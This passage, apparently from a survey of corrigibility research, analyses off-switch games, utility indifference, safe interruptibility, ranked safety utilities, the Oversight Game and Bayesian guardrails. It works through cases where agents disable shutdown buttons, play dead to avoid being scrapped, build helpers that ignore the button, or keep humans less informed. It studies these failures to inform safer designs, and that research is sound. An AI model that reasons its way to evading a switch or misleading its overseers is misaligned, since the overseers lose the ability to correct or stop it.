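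$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big)$$

The right side is the value of the better of the robot's other two options. Waiting is strictly better than either whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A robot that waits for the human to decide gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad case, so waiting has an expected value of 6. The extra 4 is the expected loss the human prevents by switching the robot off in the bad case.

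The argument works only if the human's choice is linked to $U$. If the switch shut the robot off at random half the time, as a power cut might, waiting would be worth only half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now let the human choose wrongly with probability $p$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting in the same example is worth

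$$0.6\,(1-p) \times 10 \;-\; 0.4\,p \times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10p$$

This is more than 2 only when $p$ is below 0.4. If the robot assigns probability $q$ to the action being good, waiting is worth $10(q - p)$ and acting is worth $10(2q - 1)$. Waiting then beats acting only if $p < 1 - q$, so the human must be less likely to make a mistake than the robot.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which the robot stops waiting |
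|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 9.49 | 0.1% |

The size of the possible loss also matters. If a bad action lost 100 instead of 10, a robot that was 99% sure its action was good would still wait for a human who erred up to about 9% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they split the incentive to wait into two parts:

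$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of a human whose choices follow $U$, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss that the human's interference would cause if it were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The first term is small because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler doesn't know, and they think that such a car shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

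*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief about $U$ and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The pattern is less regular in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), where two robots can each act or ask for supervision. In some cases where the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict, one of them asks for supervision more often as the human becomes less rational.

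In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### Fully updated deference

The table also shows the main objection to this approach. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't, so its incentive to defer shrinks as it learns. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, after the title of an entry on the website Arbital. A robot that has learned all it can about the human's goal, and is 99.9% sure of its plan, will ignore a human who errs one time in a hundred.

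With a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than acting, but its advantage in the example shrinks from 4 at $q = 0.6$ to 0.1 at $q = 0.99$. Even a small penalty for asking can outweigh that advantage. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 post by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the main results of the off-switch game require human feedback to carry no penalty.

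The robot may also be able to learn what the human wants in other ways. Suppose it could disable its switch, find out for certain, and then decide. In the example, this plan is worth 6, as much as waiting for a perfect human and more than waiting for one who even occasionally makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as an important limitation that, in their model, the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal.

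Assistance-game researchers have two replies. One is that a robot that has correctly learned what the human wants ought to overrule mistakes, as in the case of the toddler. Smitha Milli and colleagues supported this with a 2017 theorem that if the robot's posterior over the goal is correct, its departures from orders do no harm on average. The other reply, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is that a robot that knows the human's preferences perfectly may still lack some crucial fact that the human has, so the human may be right to stop it.

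According to the first reply, the robot will resist, and this is not bad. That is convincing as long as the robot's beliefs are correct. But people want an off switch largely for when something has gone wrong, and the fault may lie in the robot's beliefs. The second reply helps only while the robot knows that the human might have information it lacks.

### Wrong priors and programming errors

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs a game in which a programming error removes the robot's incentive to obey. The human's goal $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. The human knows $\theta$ and recommends an action. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$.

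A robot with the error always takes the risky action, even if it infers $\theta$ perfectly from the human's advice, because it calculates that the action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1. In the 5% of cases with both the error and $\theta = 1$, the human loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human expects a loss whatever the advice. Adding a shutdown button after the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing and so ignores the order to shut down.

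Carey says that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game is 99.9% sure that its action is good and believes the human errs 1% of the time. One press of the switch lowers its confidence to about 91%, and a second lowers it to about 9% if the human's errors are independent. But if its prior gives zero probability to the action being bad, it will interpret every press as a mistake. This is the realizability problem again, applied to goals instead of worlds. *Human Control* (2023) notes that an inaccurate prior can prevent instructions from correcting important errors in a CIRL agent.

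Milli and colleagues proposed a check for such faults. Their robot follows orders for a fixed number of steps and tests whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it obeys from then on. Carey objects that the check may depend on the faulty part. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. When the human keeps ordering the good one, the orders match the model's predictions, so the robot passes the test and then performs the bad one forever, which means it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

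Carey therefore wants a small module that can shut the robot down even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The module should be simple enough to verify, and the robot should have no incentive to remove it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead stress that designers must represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. Both positions assume that the designers can get something exactly right, but Carey needs this only for a small piece of code. Keeping the robot from avoiding that code is also a difficult problem.

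### Actions as deliberate signals

A recent reply to the problem of wrong priors changes how the robot interprets what people do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a robot that helps a human build a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked. The human places the third and the robot places the fourth. There are two possible goals:

- For the wide shape, both remaining blocks go at the side.
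- For the tall shape, one goes at the side and one on top, in either order.

A robot using ordinary inference assumes that people act as if they were working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape might do either, with equal probability. If the robot's prior probability of the wide shape is $b$, then after it sees the human place a block at the side, its probability rises only to

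$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.2$, this is one third. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot is certain that the goal is the tall shape and puts the last block at the side. So it builds the tall shape either way. Whenever $b$ is below one third, a human who wants the wide shape can't get it, however rationally they act.

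The proposed robot assumes that people choose their actions with the robot's response in mind. A person who wants the tall shape should put a block on top, because even an ordinary robot will then almost certainly finish the shape correctly. A person who wants the wide shape should put a block at the side, because this gives an ordinary robot a small chance of responding correctly. The proposed robot therefore treats a block at the side as clear evidence that the person wants the wide shape. If the person is fully rational, the probability the robot assigns to the right goal goes to 1 from any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

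Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal solution for a class of games they call action-separable. In these games, each goal has its own set of actions that identify it, and the human gives up nothing by using one. Their algorithm can check whether a given game belongs to this class. They tested it by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

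The reply works only if people do send such signals. Someone who wants the tall shape but casually places a block at the side will get the wide shape from this robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier concerns about this sensitivity, but answer that even when the robot's model of people is wrong, the robot responds more strongly to what people do and so leaves them more control. This is plausible for a person who learns the convention. But the method still requires the true goal to be on the robot's list, so it doesn't fix Carey's sign error or a prior of zero.

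### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in a game where each player sees only part of the situation. Although both players want the same outcome and the human is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes requires the robot to bypass its off switch.

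In one of their examples, a human asks an assistant to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant obtains code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

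| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, a human with version 1.0 refuses to allow the code, because allowing it would lose them 1 on average. A human with version 2.0 allows it, because they would gain 2 on average. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. With version 1.0, running legacy code yields a payoff of 3, whereas the human would have refused it. With version 2.0, the payoff is −1, but the human would have allowed the code anyway. The human's best choices stay the same, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of strategies. The assistant avoids the off switch because it can foresee that the human, who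 can't see the code, will sometimes refuse code they would have wanted to run.

If the human knows everything the assistant knows, there is an optimal strategy in which the assistant always waits, and if the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never has to wait. Garber and colleagues show that between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the full number, the best strategy has the assistant run one type of code without asking, for an average of 4/3. If the assistant always waited, the average would be 7/6. The new information lets the pair run the code in a better set of situations, but here only if the assistant sometimes acts alone.

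Communication can also shift control toward either the human or the assistant, depending on who sends the information. Garber and colleagues add a round of messages, sent without penalty, before anyone acts. Allowing more possible messages never reduces the best achievable payoff. In the file example, the assistant needs only one bit to tell the human which type of code it has. The human can then make every decision correctly, so the assistant can always wait, and the average payoff rises to 2. If the human instead sent one bit about the version, the assistant could make every decision and the average would be the same.

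A message that reveals only part of what the assistant knows can even make the assistant defer less. For any number of messages available to the assistant, Garber and colleagues construct a game in which adding one more makes the assistant go from always waiting to almost never waiting. Restricting what the human can say may also make the assistant wait less.

Garber and colleagues argue that these results may be a concern even though the assistant bypasses the switch only when doing so raises the shared payoff, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, including perhaps their wish to stay in control. They also consider a human who draws no conclusions from the fact that the assistant has asked. More information can then lower the payoff, which may give the assistant a reason to keep the human less informed. The theorems cover only a single decision, and Garber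 and colleagues leave open how often games like their examples arise in real life.

### Solving larger games

Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies is NP-hard even in this single-decision game, so no known method is fast for every large case. Earlier experiments with assistance games used small worlds with around ten goals or fewer. Recent work tests whether approximate methods can handle many more goals, but not whether the resulting assistants accept being switched off.

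Laidlaw and colleagues built a game in Minecraft, a block-building video game. A human has a house in mind, and an assistant helps build it without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 point for each incorrect change.

They first trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. These learned to do little or nothing, because early in training most of their changes were wrong. The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates inferring the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts the blocks in the finished house and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. Tests with a simulated human, trained to imitate people, gave these averages:

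| Assistant | Share of house finished | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO earned reward only for its own changes. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant trained this way might stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

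The experiment also shows how much the model of the human matters. Simulated humans trained only to maximise reward finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Models that combined imitating real players with planning matched people's speed much better. They learned from 18 sessions with five people, which was enough for this game but would be very little for a general model of human behaviour.

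In a study, human players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it removed others. The theory predicts this behaviour for a robot that is unsure of its goal, but the player and the assistant had no conflict over who should decide.

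Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the idea to language models that can ask a question before acting. In their method, REVOIR, the model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much those answers would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, much as the robot in the off-switch game waits only if it expects the human's decision to improve the outcome.

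On a simulated cooking task with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could correct its answer afterwards, because answering first would also reveal what they meant.

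That is sensible when a wrong answer can easily be corrected, but it would be dangerous if the first action couldn't be undone and the model underestimated the damage. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may miss the value of a series of questions. Language models simulated the users in these tests, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that tests with real users are needed before deployment.

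## Accepting interruption without uncertainty about the reward

A robot that defers because it is unsure of its goal has less reason to defer as it learns. Other designs try to make an agent accept interruption however sure it is. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what such designs must achieve. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, which includes at least the following:

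- It lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps them.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
- It stays correctable as it changes itself, and creates only agents that are corrigible too.

An ordinary reward maximiser has a reason to violate all of these, even if it understands that its programmers meant it to maximise something else. Penalising deception doesn't remove this motive, because the agent still gains if it can mislead people in a way the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

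They study a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and list five requirements for its utility function (the quantity it maximises):

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds successors and helpers only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

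### Paying the agent for being shut down

Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and shutting down after a press is worth $c$. If the probability of a press is one half, an agent that leaves the button alone expects $5 + 0.5c$. If it can jam the button but loses 1 by doing so, it gets 9, so it will jam the button whenever $c$ is below 8. If it can guarantee a press, it will do so whenever $c$ is above 10. The safe range is therefore between 8 and 10, and it narrows as interfering reduces the agent's reward by less. If jamming loses the agent only 0.1, $c$ has to be at least 9.8.

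*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends the extreme option of making shutdown the agent's goal. An agent with this goal presses its own off button if it can reach it. Soares and colleagues worry that an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that people would press it. Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than it seems.

A fixed $c$ also goes out of date when the agent's prospects change. An approach called utility indifference therefore recalculates the payment. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for normal work and $U_S$ the one for shutting down. After a first action $a$, a press gives the agent $U_S$ plus the correction

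$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press. It chooses its first action exactly as an ordinary maximiser of $U_N$ would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

This meets the first requirement but fails others. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would lower its utility by 0.01. If the machines ignored the button, $U_S$ after a press would be a million lower, but the correction would rise by a million to compensate. The agent therefore keeps the 0.01 and builds machines that ignore the button.

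The agent may also press its own button to avoid bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount after tails, so it builds the arm because it then expects 10 however the coin lands.

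### Safely interruptible learners

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers an agent that is interrupted repeatedly while it learns. The paper's example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it in. An attempt to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designers still consider the boxes outside more important. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's training data is also likely to introduce a bias.

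Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as something the environment does to it. Let $I(h)$ be the probability that history $h$ calls for an interruption, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the policy the agent must then follow, and $\theta_t$ a cap on the probability of interruption. An agent with its own policy $\pi$ acts according to

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + (1 - \theta_t I(h))\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

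The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every interruption rule $I$ and interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, some sequence of caps $\theta_t$ on the probability of interruption rises to 1 while $\pi$ remains strongly asymptotically optimal on the interrupted agent's history. This means that the value of $\pi$ must approach the best possible value, with both calculated as if no further interruption will occur. A weaker version requires only weak asymptotic optimality. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several learners, describes the aim as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

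An agent that plans for interruptions fails this test. Suppose it can earn 0.9 per step by staying in the first of two states, or 1 per step by moving back and forth between them. In the second state, an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving back and forth earns a total discounted reward of 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if interruptions occur at least half the time. Staying put earns 1.8. The agent therefore avoids the state where people could interrupt it, and its total always stays 0.2 below that of the best uninterrupted policy.

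Whether a learning algorithm develops this bias depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning adds the reward to the discounted value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. When rain forces the robot to shut down outside, Q-learning still bases the value of the trip on carrying a box, while Sarsa bases it on shutting down. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, though a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

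The Q-learning theorem assumes a finite Markov decision process in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so it excludes traps. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, which is why the cap $\theta_t$ may approach 1 but usually can't equal it. One schedule that works is $\theta = 1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state. If someone presses the button on every visit, the agent ignores it with probability 10% on the hundredth visit and 1% on the ten-thousandth, for a total of about 200 ignored presses over the 10,000 visits. That may be acceptable if the button only keeps a warehouse robot out of the rain, but not if a single ignored press could send a robot off a cliff.

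Orseau and Armstrong also show that an ideal, uncomputable agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down. But an agent that meets this standard has to keep exploring, which is the danger Mentee was designed to avoid. The definition of safe interruptibility also assumes that the reward function is already correct, so the agent learns nothing about what people want when they interrupt it.

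### Planning as if the button did nothing

In a related design, the agent acts only while the shutdown signal is off, and plans as if the signal will stay off whatever happens. Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as a causal intervention in the agent's model. The agent may still predict that someone will press the button, but it calculates its future as if the press will not affect the agent.

The indifferent agent, by contrast, considers only futures in which nobody presses the button. In the coin example, an agent that instead plans as if the button did nothing gains nothing from the arm, because in its model the coin still shows tails after the arm presses the button. The plan is worth 5 with or without the arm. Soares and colleagues had suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, but left the details to later work. Such reasoning doesn't solve the problem of the machinery,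 since the agent sees no benefit in making its helpers obey a button that it treats as having no effect.

Ebtekar and Cohen raise another difficulty. Suppose the agent learns that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap the agent if it kept moving after a press. Although its model of the button is false, it models the operators accurately, so it plans to "play dead" after a press. Suppose also that it expects a reward of 1 per step for the next 100 steps, and would have to lie still for 60 of them before it could safely resume work. If it gives a press a probability of 0.1, its expected loss is six steps' reward. It would therefore give up as much as that to persuade people not to press the button, or to gain enough power that they couldn't scrap it.

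If the mechanism works, the agent never carries out this plan, because pressing the button actually stops it. But expecting to have to play dead gives the agent a motive to prevent the press beforehand. So an agent that treats the button as having no effect can still have a reason to protect itself from it, because other people expect the button to work.

The Golden Handcuffs agent also plans as if it would never yield control, but it yields to a mentor when it estimates that its own prospects are poor. Ebtekar and Cohen expect this to be more robust because a mentor can take over when something unexpected goes wrong, even if no operator has noticed and pressed a button. The agent also has no button press to plan around. People can still see when a mentor takes over, however. If they came to rely on these takeovers and punished the agent when one did not happen, a version of the same problem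 might return. The agent's aversion to unprecedented acts should then discourage drastic remedies, but no theorem covers this case.

### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes accepting oversight part of what the agent maximises. The setting is the partially observable off-switch game, with an assistant that can also send messages. The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five parts:

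| Part | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the predicted chance that the switch works stays the same, and as low as −1 if it changes |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | From 0 down to −1, the more the action changes the prospects for a set of side goals |
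| Task | Between $-B$ and $B$ |

The weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_5$ fall from top to bottom, with gaps large enough that no gain lower down can make up for a loss of deference, truthfulness or low impact:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \tfrac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5$$

Here $|c|$ is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. With $B = 1$ and $|c| = 0.5$, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. An assistant that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and gets the worst task result. Acting without permission scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is always better.

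Under the single-round theorem, an agent following the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum and, within these limits, does the task as well as it can. This holds no matter what the human knows or how often the human errs. The assistant in the earlier example, which had either legacy or modern code, would never run the code without asking. It could instead truthfully tell the human which type it has, and doing so gave the best result in that game.

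The theorem follows quite directly from a utility function that rewards waiting. The total utility is still a single number, so the agent defers because of what is rewarded, not because the utility is divided into parts. The theorem also doesn't rule out subtle manipulation. Among the truthful messages with minimum impact, the assistant picks the one most likely to produce a high task score, given how the human will react. If the task reward is badly chosen, the assistant might mislead the human by choosing which truths to tell.

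Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi gives the example of a human who always says yes to an action worth −2, when switching off would be worth −1. An obedient assistant waits for permission and then takes the harmful action. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi also assumes that the human always switches the assistant off when continuing looks worse, and that an immediate shutdown has an expected value of at least 0.

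### Learning errors and longer games

Real systems would have to learn these utilities, and Nayebi bounds the effect of mistakes. If the learned total is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, and planning falls short of the best policy by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, then in a single round

$$P(\text{violation}) \leq (\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}) \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)$$

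The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ measure by how much the weights satisfy the three conditions. In the example they are 1, 5 and 0.5, so a combined error of 0.01 allows a violation with probability up to 3.2%. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error that holds in every possible history, including those unlike any in the training data.

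The multi-step theorem covers agents that can create others, and requires every new agent to inherit the same five utilities. Its bound is much weaker. Waiting now might lead to worse scores in all later rounds, so the proof needs each margin to exceed the largest possible later loss:

$$\Delta_j > \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5)$$

The low-impact margin $\Delta_3$ is at most $\alpha_4$. The sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are larger than the fourth. The discount factor must therefore be below 1/9, which makes the agent extremely short-sighted. Nayebi gives a limit of at most 1/3 and proposes clipping rewards for discount factors above it, but clipping the task reward doesn't change this calculation.

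The bound on violations also grows exponentially with the number of rounds $T$, because it contains the factor $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}$. For $\gamma = 0.05$ and five rounds, this factor is about 168,000. The guarantee that people benefit over several rounds is even weaker. It applies only if the lowest expected task score on safe histories is at least $B$, the highest possible score, and in that case it allows no error.

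The paper also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, since such a program would also solve the halting problem. Nayebi instead proposes checking a limited number of steps by repeated simulation. But an agent passes the proposed test if the estimated frequency of violations is below one quarter, so an agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of ten would probably pass.

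### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves a trained policy unchanged and adds a layer that learns when to ask for help. At each step, the policy proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to play (act) or ask, and the human chooses at the same time whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

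The main theorem shows that, under two conditions, if the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the switch can't harm the human. The first condition is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that when any player changes their own policy, their gain or loss equals the change in a single shared function. The second, called the "ask-burden" condition, is that whatever else the human cares about, apart from this function, doesn't get worse when the agent asks less.

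Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the players the same reward, but the theorem then reduces to the fact that anything good for one player is good for the other. If their rewards differ from a common reward by at most $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 4.

In one test, a robot crossed a grid in which lava had appeared since its training. Both players lost 50 for each step into lava and 0.1 each time the agent asked or the human oversaw. At a step where the proposed action leads into lava, leaving aside a small charge for time, the shared reward is:

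| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the agent plays and the human trusts, neither can improve the result alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but an unsafe one. Overman and Bayati prove that the safe policy with the least oversight is an equilibrium among safe policies, but the general theorem that such learners reach some equilibrium doesn't establish which one. In the test, they reached a safe one. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players ended up intervening on 28.2% of steps.

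The players learned this through violations, which would be unacceptable if the lava were a real trap. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as email and smart locks. They report that the models learned to ask and oversee at risky points. One of the models played the human, so the test doesn't show how real people would share the work.

### What to specify and what to learn

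| Design | What designers specify | What the agent has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The normal goal, the shutdown goal, and what counts as a press | How its actions affect each goal |
| Safe interruptibility | A correct reward, when to interrupt, and what to do then | The value of actions without interruptions |
| Planning as if the button did nothing | The reward, and which signal to treat as always off | How the world works, including people's reactions |
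| Ranked utilities | Five measures and the gaps between their weights | Accurate scores in every situation |
| Oversight Game | Unsafe actions and the price of asking and overseeing | When to ask and when to oversee |
| Assistance game | A prior over goals and a model of human behaviour | The human's goal |

In an assistance game, the designers don't need to write down the goal, but the robot obeys only as long as it believes that the human's choice carries useful information. Soares and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its designers expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. The system is uncertain about the facts, so it can learn from them whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it is certain of the rule that turns those facts into a goal, so it can still resist being switched off when they want it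 to stop drugging people.

The other designs don't depend on the human's decision being informative. In a single round, a sign error like Carey's in the task part of a ranked utility wouldn't stop the agent from waiting, as long as the faulty score stayed between $-B$ and $B$. But a sign error in the deference part would make the agent act without permission.

These designs therefore depend on definitions that may be as hard to get right as the goal itself. Even "shut down" is unclear for an agent that is constructing a building. If it drops the controls of a crane, it may hurt someone, but if it first takes down everything it has built, parts of it must keep running for days. Soares and colleagues also leave open how much effort an agent should put into staying interruptible. An agent told to preserve its button no matter what might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that the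 button works.

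## A Bayesian check on another agent's actions

Most of the designs so far change the agent itself. Another option is to leave the agent unchanged and put a check between it and the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a separate Bayesian predictor that estimates, before each action, how likely the action is to violate a safety specification. They call a violation "harm" and the check a "guardrail". The guardrail rejects any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and the agent has to choose another. Nobody can test a system in every possible situation in advance, so the guardrail assesses only the actions the agent proposes.

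### Why the average can be too low

Suppose an agent in a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. The predictor has three hypotheses about the pipe behind it:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pipe | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Worn pipe | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Cracked pipe | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 |

An ordinary Bayesian predictor adds up the products and estimates the risk at 0.081. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail lets the agent open the valve. But if the pipe is cracked, the true risk is 0.6, more than seven times the estimate.

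If the posterior is well calibrated, about 8% of such actions will end in harm, so the average is the right figure for someone who wants the best result on average. But the actual risk in the plant may be higher. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A vote may go against that member, but the committee's highest estimate of the risk can't be lower than that member's.

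If the check used the highest risk estimate from any hypothesis, the least plausible hypothesis could block every action. The cautious rule therefore picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that hypothesis's estimate of the risk. Here it picks the cracked-pipe hypothesis, estimates the risk at 0.6 and rejects the action. The pessimistic agent of 2020 similarly planned for the worst plausible world-model, but as part of its own planning rather than as a check on another agent.

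### The bound for independent data

Let $h_\nu(x)$ be the probability of harm under world-model $\nu$ if the agent takes action $x$ in its present situation, and let $w(\nu \mid D)$ be the posterior after data $D$. The cautious hypothesis is

$$\tilde{\nu} = \arg\max_\nu\; w(\nu \mid D)\, h_\nu(x)$$

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, then with probability 1 there is some number of observations $N$ after which

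$$h_\mu(x) \leq h_{\tilde{\nu}}(x)$$

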